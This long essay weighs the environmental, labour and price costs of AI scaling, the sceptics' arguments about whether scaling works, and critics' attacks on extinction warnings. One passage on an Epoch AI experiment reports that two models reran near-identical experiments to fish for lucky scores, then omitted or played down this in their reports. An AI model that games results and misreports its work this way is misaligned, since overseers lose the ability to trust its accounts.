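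The correction removes a striking example but doesn't resolve the wider complaint. Outsiders had to guess because companies rarely published the details, and Patterson and colleagues agreed with Strubell that researchers should report their energy use. Training has also grown since then. At the average emissions of American electricity, 341 grams per kWh, the 0.31 TWh for Grok 4 comes to about 106,000 tonnes. That is about 370 times the uncorrected estimate, even though that estimate was much too high for the search it described.

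### Water in Cerrillos

The error in *Empire of AI* concerned a data centre that Google wanted to build in Cerrillos, a municipality of about 88,000 people near Santiago, Chile. Hao wrote that it could need more than a thousand times as much water as all the residents. Andy Masley, who runs an effective altruism group in Washington, questioned the figure, and Hao (2025) traced the mistake to a Chilean government document that gave the residents' water use in litres when the numbers were in cubic metres, a unit 1,000 times larger.

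Google told the government that the centre could use 169 litres of water a second, or about 5.33 billion litres a year. The residents of Cerrillos used about 5.10 billion litres in 2019. By her corrected calculation, the centre could therefore have used about 4.5% more water than all the residents combined.

Masley (2025), in *Empire of AI is wildly misleading about AI water use*, thinks even that is too high. He puts the centre's likely use at 0.22 times the residents' and 3 percent of the municipal system's. Hao used the maximum that Google would have had permission to draw, and a data centre may draw much less. She replies that scientists haven't agreed on how much to discount the maximum, and that operators can ask for more later. Amazon, for instance, sought a 48 percent increase for three data centres in Spain. Her wording, that the centre "could use" this much, is fair, but readers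 might easily mistake a legal maximum for a prediction.

The residents had a reasonable case even without the extra factor of a thousand. Masley's lower figure still equals the home water use of about 19,000 people, and the country has had some fifteen years of drought. According to WIRED (2025), a court ordered Google to reconsider how climate change might affect the local aquifer, and Google halted the project.

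Hao also corrected her statement that AI could "consume" 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of fresh water a year by 2027. That global estimate was for withdrawal, which includes water that a power station takes from a river for cooling and then puts back. Consumption covers only the water that doesn't return, such as water that evaporates.

Each prompt uses very little water, as with electricity. At Google's rate, cooling for 2.5 billion prompts a day takes about 650,000 litres, which a single American golf course can easily use. But the Google data centre that used the most water, in Iowa, consumed about 10 million litres a day in 2024. Fengqi You, an engineer at Cornell University, told WIRED that AI's water use is not a nationwide crisis in America but will be "a big problem" where water is already short. Hao cites a Bloomberg investigation that found two-thirds of new AI data centres are going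 to such places. Companies can cool their machines with less water, but this usually takes more electricity.

### Bills and air near data centres

Data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, but more than a fifth of Ireland's and more than a quarter of Virginia's. Many people there worry that they will pay for the industry's growth through their electricity bills.

Data centres might raise other customers' electricity bills, but this is not inevitable. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $600 million a year and sells 10 TWh, so customers pay 6 cents per kWh towards those costs. A data centre then buys another 2 TWh a year. If the grid has spare capacity, the same $600 million is spread over 12 TWh, and everyone pays 5 cents. If the grid needs new lines and power stations costing $240 million a year, and all customers share the cost, everyone pays 7 cents. If the data centre pays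 the $240 million itself, nobody else's bill has to rise.

In the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI*, Kauf (2026) compares changes in electricity demand and retail prices from 2019 to 2024 across American states, the European Union and parts of Asia, and concludes that rising demand doesn't necessarily raise prices. This is evidence against the claim that data centres always make electricity more expensive. However, the comparison ends before most of the AI boom, and a state's average can hide higher bills in one area. The IEA also warns that data centres arrive faster than utilities can build and often reserve more power than they first use, so other customers may pay for equipment that is partly idle.

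Local air pollution is harder to avoid when companies burn gas beside the data centre. Some do this because a grid connection can take years. Kauf counts 47 gigawatts of such projects under development or proposed in the United States, compared with about one gigawatt for the largest AI data centres running today. Only about a fifth had started clearing land or building by early 2026, so many will never open. The IEA expects 15 to 27 gigawatts worldwide by 2030.

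People downwind of a gas turbine breathe most of its pollutants other than carbon dioxide, which does the same harm wherever it is emitted. Hao told Drilled that the turbines at xAI's Memphis data centre emit thousands of tons of pollution into working-class areas that have had dirty air for decades. More people may soon live near large AI data centres, as 19 of the 21 under construction in America are within 65 kilometres of a city of at least 100,000 people. Concerns about local pollution help explain why many communities have voted against data centres, even though AI's share of global emissions is small.

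### The people who prepare the data

In January 2023, *Time* published the best-known investigation of AI data work, by Billy Perrigo. He found that Kenyans employed by an outsourcing company, Sama, had labelled descriptions of sexual abuse, violence and suicide for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for ChatGPT. The workers took home between $1.32 and $2 an hour, while OpenAI paid Sama $12.50 an hour for their work. Sama said the $12.50 also had to cover its other costs. Workers told Perrigo that the material had left them mentally scarred.

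Sama had already ended the work in February 2022, months ahead of schedule. In May 2023 more than 150 people who had moderated or labelled content for Facebook, TikTok and ChatGPT voted in Nairobi to form a union. A union lets workers bargain together, but organising in one city may not raise pay much, because an outsourcing company can lose a contract to a cheaper rival in another country.

Scaling creates the need for this work because large models require more text than anyone can read beforehand, so developers need people to teach the system what to block. Hao argues that small systems with carefully chosen data avoid this kind of labour. The low pay was a separate decision. OpenAI's contracts with Sama were worth about $200,000, so paying ten times as much would have cost about $2 million, which a company of OpenAI's size could easily afford. Better labour laws could raise wages without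 making any model smaller, but they would do less about the trauma, because higher pay doesn't make the descriptions less disturbing.

### More expensive phones

People who have never used AI may also pay for scaling when they buy a phone, because phone makers and data centres compete for memory chips. *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more* (Gangwar, 2026) summarises a December 2026 forecast by IDC, a market research firm. AI orders and long-term supply agreements now take up about half of the world's capacity to make the main kinds of memory. IDC expects the average smartphone price to rise by 28.7 percent in 2026 and by another 16.5 percent in 2027. That would take it from roughly $455 in 2025 to $682, an increase of about 50 percent.

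Someone who replaces a phone with a similar one will probably see a smaller price increase than the average. IDC expects each major brand to raise its prices by 10 to 30 percent in 2027. The average price rises faster partly because the cheapest phones are disappearing, which would raise the average even if every other price stayed the same.

For people with little money, the main problem is that cheap phones are disappearing. Manufacturers shipped 533 million phones priced below $200 in 2025, and IDC expects about 180 million in 2027, a fall of 353 million. Total shipments should fall by about 314 million in that time, so cheap phones account for the entire drop. Apple, which sells mostly expensive phones, should ship only 2.8 percent fewer in 2027, while Android shipments should fall by 15.8 percent.

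These are forecasts, and IDC has cut its figure for 2027 by 72 million phones since August. But they are much stronger evidence than global energy totals for the critics' claim about who pays. People who can no longer afford a phone will also get little use from a free chatbot. IDC doesn't expect the shortage to ease until the second half of 2028, because manufacturers will probably supply AI companies first.

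### Does efficiency lower the total?

The cost of a given AI result is falling fast. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been dropping about 13-fold a year. The rate depends on the task. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites one analysis in which the cost of a correct answer fell about 24-fold a year on one set of mathematics problems and only about 3-fold on another. The energy used for each AI task has also fallen, by at least tenfold a year according to the IEA, and Google reports a 33-fold fall for its median prompt in a single year.

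If efficiency keeps improving, the environmental problem might seem likely to solve itself. Patterson and colleagues at Google predicted something similar in *The Carbon Footprint of Machine Learning Training Will Plateau, Then Shrink* (2022), and they had a good precedent. The paper reports that the world's data centres increased their computing capacity by 550 percent in the years after 2010 while using only 6 percent more energy, because efficiency rose almost as fast as demand.

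With AI it has not. If the energy per task fell to a tenth in 2025 while AI-focused centres used 50 percent more electricity, then the amount of work they did must have grown about 15-fold, because

15 × 0.1 = 1.5

The major AI companies reported three times as many active users over roughly the same period, so each user would be getting about five times as much work out of AI. This estimate is rough because not every kind of task became ten times more efficient, but it fits the shift from short answers to agents. Prices follow the same pattern. *The Price of Progress* reports that the cost of running the newest leading models on benchmarks has risen 3- to 18-fold a year, while the cost of matching an older model's score has fallen sharply.

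It is harder to say how much of the growth is due to efficiency. People may be using more AI because it has become cheaper, as the Jevons paradox implies, or because it has become better. Hausfather calculates that his eight weeks of work would have taken 950 kWh on chips from 2020 instead of 170 kWh. But he would probably have used agents much less at the older chips' prices, so the 780 kWh difference is not a measure of the energy that efficiency saved him.

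Over the next few years, data centres' total electricity use probably depends more on construction than on efficiency. Ritchie notes that the IEA's four scenarios, including one in which efficiency improves faster than expected, differ by only about 100 TWh from the central forecast for 2030, because it takes years to build data centres and connect them to power. Companies that can't get more electricity will use better chips to do more with what they have. That already seems to be happening. Epoch AI found that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

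Cleaner electricity would cut emissions even if total electricity use kept rising. Hausfather calculates that running his AI agents on a mostly clean grid would remove about 90 percent of their carbon footprint. But many planned American data centres would generate their own power, nearly three-quarters of it from natural gas.

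## Whether scaling works and whether it is worth the cost

People who disagree about whether scaling works are often talking about different claims. There are at least four:

1. More scale keeps lowering a model's error.
2. Lower error brings new abilities.
3. Those abilities will eventually amount to AGI.
4. The result is worth what it costs.

Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the next. An investor might expect AGI within five years and still think that competition will wipe out the profits. Kaplan and colleagues measured how error falls as models grow, and few well-known sceptics denied that it does. Sceptics doubted that lower error would bring understanding, general intelligence or a decent return, and some of these doubts have held up much better than others.

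### What the sceptics argued

In 2020, a year before *Stochastic Parrots*, Emily Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words to something outside language. They imagined two people stranded on separate islands who send each other messages through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns which replies usually follow which messages, and takes one person's place. It can manage small talk, but when the other islander meets a bear and asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, the octopus cannot help, having never seen a bear or a stick.

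Bender and Koller could accept that the octopus would keep getting better at predicting messages, since their point was that prediction isn't understanding. One could reply that enough messages about sticks and bears might teach the octopus what to do, much as people blind from birth learn a lot about colour from conversation. The leading models also now learn from images and from whether the programs they write run, as well as from text. The octopus argument doesn't settle whether these newer systems grasp meaning.

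Gary Marcus made a more practical case in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (Nautilus, March 2022). He pointed out that Kaplan's team had measured how well models predict words, not how well they comprehend them. He also thought the scaling laws might stop holding, as Moore's law for computer chips arguably had, and that the field was "perhaps already approaching a point of diminishing returns". When he and a colleague told OpenAI's GPT-3 that someone had poured a teaspoon of grape juice into their cranberry juice, it continued the story by having the person drink it and die.

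Marcus's best evidence was a 2021 competition to play NetHack, a computer game that generates a new dungeon every time. A program that followed explicit rules beat the best neural networks by three to one. Marcus concluded that neural networks work well on cases similar to their training data and do poorly on new ones. He later told Communications of the ACM that the essay was about why scaling would not lead to AGI. That is a fair description of its main argument, but he had also suggested in it that progress was already slowing.

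Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, has the most developed alternative, which he set out in a 2022 position paper. Wollowski (2024), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, summarises it as a plan for machines that learn more like animals and people. LeCun wants to build "world models", which predict what will happen in the physical world if the system takes a particular action. A language model can give a probability to every possible next word because the vocabulary is limited. Nobody can list every possible next frame of a video, so a world model would predict the parts that matter, such as a cup falling, and ignore the exact pattern of the splash.

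In talks from 2023 LeCun also argued that language models' mistakes must pile up, because they produce an answer one token at a time. If each token has a chance e of taking the answer irreparably wrong, the chance that an answer of n tokens stays right is

P = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token has a one in a thousand chance of introducing an error, an answer of 1,000 tokens has a 37 percent chance of being correct, and one of 10,000 tokens has a chance of about one in 22,000. This calculation assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. A model that detects its error and tries again can do far better.

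LeCun left Meta to found AMI, a company that builds world models and has raised a reported $1 billion, so he now has a financial stake in the argument. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he told a conference in Paris that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online. By October he was conceding that language models excel at programming and mathematics, where sequences are predictable, according to a Chinese account of a talk in Seoul (凤凰网, *“AI教父”杨立昆：下一代AI须理解现实世界*, 2026). But he noted that a teenager learns to drive in a few hours of practice, while nobody has built a car that can drive itself everywhere.

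Later that month he and Randall Balestriero published a paper on a small model trained on well-chosen data. They report that it forms a better picture of the world than a language model 660 times larger, according to Cadot (2026), in *Yann LeCun tient peut-être la preuve que la taille d'un LLM*. The result is useful to anyone who wants smaller systems, but a model that represents the world well is still some way from a robot that can do physical tasks such as cleaning a kitchen.

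Many researchers shared at least part of this scepticism. In a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI 2025), 76 percent of respondents thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Karen Hao often cites this survey. According to *Teun van der Weij's Shortform*, the sample was 475 people, 67 percent of them academics and 19 percent from companies. Company researchers might have answered differently, since they see models before the public does.

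The question was also narrower than people tend to assume, because it asked only about AGI, though it covered all the methods in use in early 2025 and not only language models. Someone who expected scaling to produce impressive new abilities could still answer "very unlikely". And if AGI arrives with the help of a method invented since then, the 76 percent may have been right.

### What happened in 2025 and 2026

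FrontierMath is a set of mathematics problems that Epoch AI commissioned from specialists, who might need several days to solve the hardest ones. When Epoch AI launched Tier 4, the top level, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of its problems. Later scores come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*.

| Model | Version of the test | Score on Tier 4 |
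|---|---|---|
| Best model in July 2025 | Original | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | Original | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Original | 38% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Revised | 83.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Revised | 97.6% |

The change of version matters because Epoch AI corrected 12 of the 48 original Tier 4 problems in June 2026 and removed 7 more, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026). That means only 29 of the original problems were sound. If no model could get credit for a faulty problem, the 18 that GPT-5.4 Pro solved were 62 percent of the sound ones. Repairs to the test could therefore explain about half of the jump from 38 to 83 percent. They can't explain much of the whole rise since launch, because the same adjustment lifts the launch score only from 5 percent to about 8.

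Another worry is that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the solutions to 28 of the original 48 problems. However, Epoch AI found that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55 percent of the 20 problems OpenAI had never seen and 25 percent of the other 28. The difference could be chance, but it is the opposite of what one would expect if the model had memorised the answers.

Marcus's point about unfamiliar situations has held up less well than his point about word prediction. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can work out how a new, game-like environment behaves. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent and Astra 99.9 percent, and that Astra played more efficiently than the human baseline on 96 percent of the levels. OpenAI changed two settings in the software it used to run Astra, and says neither change was aimed at this test. The two models scored almost the same on a set of biology tasks, with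 59.9 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 60.3 percent for Astra.

Kaplan and colleagues had warned that smooth progress in error might hide sudden changes in ability, and these scores fit that warning. METR uses a measure less prone to sudden jumps, which is how long people need to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. Import AI's *Automating AI Research* (2026) gives about 30 seconds for the best model of 2022 and about 12 hours for one released in early 2026, a 1,440-fold increase. If training compute grew fivefold a year over those four years, it grew 625-fold in total, which would cut the error by about 28 percent on Kaplan's curve. So a modest fall in error accompanied a very large change in what people could use the models for, although not all of that change came from bigger training runs.

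### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, from 1859, says where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes a proof of 17 million lines in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians ran the proof through several checking programs and confirmed it the next day.

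Almost nobody expected this so soon. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10 percent chance that anyone would solve another of the Millennium problems, which include Riemann, by the end of the year. OpenAI had solved one of them, Navier–Stokes, in September and released 706 significant results at once in October.

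The proof is also a good test of LeCun's formula. If each of its 17 million lines had a one-in-a-million chance of containing a fatal error, the whole proof would be correct about once in 24 million attempts. But errors accumulate as LeCun described only where nothing catches them, and the proof is correct because Lean rejects any invalid step, which somebody can then fix.

Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but said it had not changed his mind. Claude did not do the work alone, because Alpöge guided it for months. They also relied on Lean and its library of more than two million lines of existing mathematics, which took people years to write. Medicine and business have no equivalent. Marcus compares the proof to the computer Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov, a great achievement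 in chess that had little use elsewhere.

He has a point about Lean. It is a system of explicit rules, so a neural network working with it is close to the hybrid he recommended in 2022. But the comparison with Deep Blue is weak, because Deep Blue could only play chess, while people use Claude to write software, search documents and draft letters.

The proof doesn't refute Bender and Koller either. A Lean proof consists entirely of symbols that follow rules, and checking it doesn't require understanding what a prime number is. They could consistently say that a system without meaning should be good at exactly this kind of mathematics. But that makes the charge of lacking meaning much less damaging. Lack of understanding is a poor reason to expect a system to be useless if the system can still settle the most famous question in mathematics.

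Eliezer Yudkowsky drew a much darker conclusion. In a post quoted in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he wrote that the methods should make AI very good "at anything you can definitely test", including improving AI. He compared the news to a private company announcing that it had made a million tons of partly enriched uranium. Despite their different tones, Marcus and Yudkowsky both think AI advances fastest where a computer can check the answer, but they disagree about how much of the world can be checked that way.

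### What AI still could not do

AI research is an awkward case because researchers can measure whether a new training method works, but only slowly and with a lot of random variation. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) describes an experiment at Epoch AI in which two models were each given 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips and asked to invent a training method. The target was to match the improvement from a recent method by human researchers, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper describing that method.

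GPT-5.6 Sol reached 35 percent of the human method's gain on a generous reading, and 15 percent once Owen and Bye allowed for how much slower its method was. Claude Fable 5 failed to improve on the starting point. Both models reran almost identical experiments until one happened to score well. Fable 5 described this in its notes as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" but barely mentioned it in its report, and Sol left it out of its report altogether. Lean rejects a bad proof however many times it is submitted, but rerunning a noisy experiment can produce a good score by chance, so people had to check everything the models claimed.

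Newer models that probably knew the human method from their training data did better but still didn't match its results. This suggests that they struggle both to come up with ideas and to carry them out. Owen and Bye add that recent models score far better than models from a year earlier would have, and they expect to repeat the test.

*AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter AI as Normal Technology, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. Agents spent six days on the central questions of two unpublished papers, a very small sample. The agents did all the engineering without help, but the papers' own authors rejected both results.

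Even in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, the models have limits when they work alone on a small budget. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom picked 68 unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and allowed $300 for each. Astra solved two of them (3 percent). Two new theorems for about $20,000 would have been sensational in 2024, but Astra is still far from solving every problem it is given.

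These results make it hard to say that AGI has arrived, but they do not show that scaling can't produce it. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported for METR in November that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. Arguments based on what the models failed to do in October will probably need frequent revision.

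### Which kind of scaling produced the gains?

When Kaplan's team wrote in 2020, scaling mostly meant pre-training, the initial run in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now also rely on other methods.

| Source of improvement | How it works | More computing power? |
|---|---|---|
| Larger pre-training runs | A bigger model learns from more text | Yes, before release |
| Reinforcement learning | The model attempts tasks, and rewards strengthen whatever succeeded | Yes, before release |
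| Longer reasoning or more attempts | The model works longer on each question | Yes, with every use |
| Better algorithms | The same computing power gives a better result | No |

Nobody outside the companies knows how much each of these contributed. OpenAI attributes Astra to "big bets across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment" without saying how much each mattered. After the 706 results in October, Marcus (2026), in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, complained that the company had not disclosed its procedure, its failure rate or how it trained the model. He thought the system could be a real step towards AGI or a clever use of Lean, and that outsiders couldn't tell which.

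GPT-5 Pro solved six Tier 4 problems in one run and eight across two, so a second attempt raised its score from 13 to 17 percent. The share of problems a model solves at least once tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of attempts, so going from 16 attempts to 32 helps about as much as going from one to two. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times and titled its article *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*. Faulty problems may explain part of that limit. Still, Astra's score suggests that more attempts with the old model would not have been enough and that a better model was needed.

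Better algorithms usually arrive in small steps. *An apple picking model for AI R&D* gives the example of Muon, a 2024 training method that cut the time for a standard small training run from 31.4 minutes to 24.9, which is equivalent to having about 26 percent more computing power. It would take seven such improvements to match the fivefold increase in training compute that the industry buys in a year.

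If scaling means only larger pre-training runs, the sceptics can fairly say that it was not enough, since the companies added so much else. That would not fully support Marcus, who said that the field needed explicit rules, because much of what the companies added was further training of neural networks. If scaling means using more computing power in any form, it has worked far better than he or most forecasters expected. Both sides should choose a definition and keep to it. Otherwise, either side can change what counts as scaling to suit its argument.

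The choice of which training stage to scale matters less to people who object to the costs, because a data centre affects its neighbours in much the same way whichever stage it is running.

### Is it worth the cost?

Marcus and LeCun both doubt that AI will repay its investors. After the Riemann proof, Marcus wrote that AI was still not trustworthy enough for many uses or profitable enough to justify the spending, and noted that the news had hardly moved Anthropic's share price. LeCun warned in June of a "big bubble explosion" unless AI companies raise their prices (Constantin, 2026, *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble*). They may be right, since a proof about prime numbers doesn't help people with everyday tasks such as tax returns, but profit is a poor measure of AI's value to people other than its investors.

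Critics of scaling have to concede some points. It is now much harder to dismiss large models as a confidence trick, or to call their results mediocre, as Ed Zitron does. It is also harder to promise that small, specialised systems could replace them, because the most impressive results came from large general-purpose models. LeCun's small model may eventually help the critics on this last point, if somebody turns it into something people can use.

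Their argument about who bears the burdens has weakened much less. More capable AI brings greater benefits, which makes it harder to argue that the burdens outweigh the benefits overall. But it doesn't weaken the argument that the people bearing those burdens should have agreed to them or been compensated.

The argument about concentrated power has become stronger. A few companies controlling systems that can do original science is more serious than the same companies controlling a mediocre chatbot, which would be a problem for competition regulators, and OpenAI produced its 706 results with a model it had not released. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* adds that whichever company automates AI research first stands to gain a decisive advantage, which gives all of them a reason to take people out of the process. Owen and Bye's results suggest that nobody has automated AI research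 yet. If someone does, critics who never believed in superintelligence will have as much reason to worry about who owns the system as doomers have to worry about its goals.

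## The critics' case against extinction warnings

Critics of scaling complain about pollution, pay and power, and those complaints would stand whether or not AI will one day kill everyone. Many of them also attack extinction warnings because they think the warnings themselves do harm. They had new warnings to attack in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, backed him up and put the chance that AI causes human extinction within ten years at more than 10 percent. Stoller (2026), in *Under Cover Of AI Doomsday, Big Tech Is Writing Its Own Rules*, counted more than 110 million views of Coxon's post.

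The critics' three main charges are that extinction warnings distract people from present harm, help the companies whose staff issue them, and come from an ideology that doomers share with the people racing to build AGI. All three could be true even if AI were very dangerous.

### The distraction argument

The distraction argument is the claim that talk of extinction draws attention, money or regulation away from present harm. *Nature* made it in a 2023 editorial that called for people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Most versions appear in opinion pieces and leave some of their steps unstated. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, filled in the steps:

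1. Talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, helps companies steer discussion towards future risks, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts from dealing with the harm AI does today.
3. So it distracts from dealing with that harm.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but there is little evidence for the first premise, which is a causal claim. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, as extinction was becoming a public topic. Swoboda and colleagues think ChatGPT explains both, since it excited investors and alarmed doomers. They also point out that tobacco and energy executives gained plenty of influence over policy by playing down risks. The team is not neutral, since one of them, Uuk, works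 at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Still, anyone who blames the warnings for the investment has to account for ChatGPT's effect on investors.

The argument also needs another step to show that people should stop warning about extinction. A fire alarm distracts everyone in an office, and whether that is bad depends on whether there is a fire. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, calls the reality of the risk a core issue for this reason. Any distraction is a waste if the risk is imaginary, but if it is real, critics have to show that the distraction does more harm than the warnings do good.

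How much extinction warnings distract from other problems depends on which resource people are competing for. Public concern, research money and regulators' time are limited in different ways, so evidence about one doesn't settle the question for the others.

### Do warnings make people care less about present harm?

Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested how extinction warnings affect public concern. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

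The researchers had one group read five headlines and opening passages about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Other groups read five about its immediate harms or five about its benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*, so that the texts would differ in topic but not in writing quality. Everyone then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter.

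The table compares people who read the extinction headlines with the control group. The last column adjusts for the many effects the researchers tested, since a few would look real by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Clear effect? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause existential harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | Yes |
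| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's ability to cause immediate harm | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | Borderline |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | No |

If the headlines distracted people, the last six rows should show falls, but only one does. In May, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harm would matter somewhat less, a result that just missed the usual standard for statistical significance. The fall did not reappear in June's larger sample, and the June figures make a fall of more than about 0.2 points unlikely. June was not an exact repeat, because the May sample was half British. In every group, people thought AI was more likely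 to cause immediate harm than existential harm.

This is good evidence that a few alarming articles don't make people care less about bias or job losses, but much weaker evidence about institutions. The participants read five headlines once, answered straight away, and could give everything a high score. An editor can't put every story on the front page, and a parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on benefit fraud software. People might therefore hear less about biased software even if they care about it as much as ever.

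Two critics of the industry describe public reactions that fit the experimental results. In *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, Barrett (2026) describes going to a meeting with a member of Congress in suburban New Jersey, days after Coxon resigned, and hearing his neighbours ask about data centres and about self-improving machines taking over the world. In *The politics and possibilities of 'AI could kill us all'*, Merchant (2026) doesn't believe that AI will exterminate anyone but thinks the alarm may help the movement against big technology companies.

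Some people who want more public pressure on AI companies worry instead that warnings about extinction don't hold people's attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have not produced lasting campaigns, partly because people avoid thinking about death and find exponential growth hard to imagine. Their evidence suggests that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If that is right, doomers may benefit from talking about present harm.

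### Research money and regulators' time

Whether extinction warnings take research money from AI ethics depends mainly on whether total funding is fixed. Suppose funders spend $100 million a year on the effects of AI, split evenly between ethics and safety. If the warnings raise safety's share to 70 percent and the total stays the same, ethics funding drops from $50 million to $30 million. If the warnings also double the total, ethics funding rises to $60 million. At a 30 percent share, ethics funding stays at $50 million if the total reaches about $167 million.

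Nobody has properly measured whether extinction warnings draw attention and resources away from AI's present harms. Häggström cites figures suggesting that AI ethics gained both during the rest of 2023, after two open letters brought extinction into the news, though he warns that much else was changing at the time. Open Philanthropy has funded much of the work on AI safety, but given its ties to effective altruism, it might otherwise have spent the money on malaria prevention rather than fairness research. But researchers' time is harder to expand than funding, since a student who writes a thesis on deceptive AI can't write another on welfare algorithms in the same years.

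The argument is most plausible for regulators, who have few staff and limited time. *Nature* complained partly about whose views were being heard. *Big bang, low bar*, a 2024 reply to the editorial, acknowledges that extinction had by then become a topic in the White House, in Downing Street and at a British government summit at Bletchley Park.

That attention did not stop politicians from acting on present harms. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of California's governor, Gavin Newsom, who signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk from the largest models. Joe Biden's executive order on AI, which Donald Trump revoked in 2025, covered bias, fraud and job losses. A law can also address both present harms and catastrophic risk. If companies have to report serious incidents, officials will hear about a chatbot that encouraged a suicide as well as an agent that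 escaped from a test.

Some laws would force a choice between addressing present harms and preventing a future catastrophe. A law that applied only once AI reached some future level of ability would not regulate today's systems, and a company might prefer it for that reason. Cleaning racist text out of training data may reduce bias, but it would do little to stop a superintelligence. So critics have good reason to check whether each proposal neglects present harms, but not to assume that every law about catastrophe does.

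In *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, Bode (2026) thinks the press is missing a deadlier story, that American regulators "no longer function". He may be right about the coverage, but talk of extinction did not cause the regulators to fail. A law against dangerous superintelligence would also need working regulators, just as much as a law against biased hiring software would.

### Are the warnings a sales pitch?

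Richard Seymour made the best-known recent case that extinction warnings are a sales pitch, in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026). He uses the term "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for criticism that "both feeds and feeds on hype". He argues that a technology that could end humanity must be enormously powerful, so warning about it also promotes it to investors as worth huge sums of money. In *The extinction pitch*, a reprint of the essay, Seymour (2026) adds that such claims have not hurt Anthropic's value, which internal reports put at $965 billion.

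Other critics emphasise different motives. Stoller accuses AI executives of having "engineered a slow-motion panic" just as Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and says the companies are using the panic to write their own rules. Barrett calls the executives' warnings misdirection, and Ball, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, describes extinction as a story the industry has imposed. Newport, in *Dear AI Companies*, imagines Ford announcing that its F-150 trucks might soon burst into flames and that it can't prevent this while less cautious carmakers exist.

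The theory that extinction warnings are a sales pitch is plausible for AI because an AI able to outwit humanity would presumably also be very good at office work. It wouldn't make sense for the trucks in Newport's comparison, since nobody would think a truck was better because it might catch fire.

Accelerationists such as Jensen Huang and David Sacks also suspect ulterior motives. They worry that the panic will lead to too much regulation, while Stoller worries that it will lead to weak regulation written by the industry.

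The charge can mean that the people giving the warnings are lying, that the warnings make their companies richer, or that the warnings deserve less trust. There is little evidence of lying. Seymour himself doesn't doubt that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. In *The A.I. Industry will never rein itself in*, Karpf (2026), also a critic of the industry, rejects the idea that the warnings are just marketing, but adds that other people have no reason to believe them just because those giving them do.

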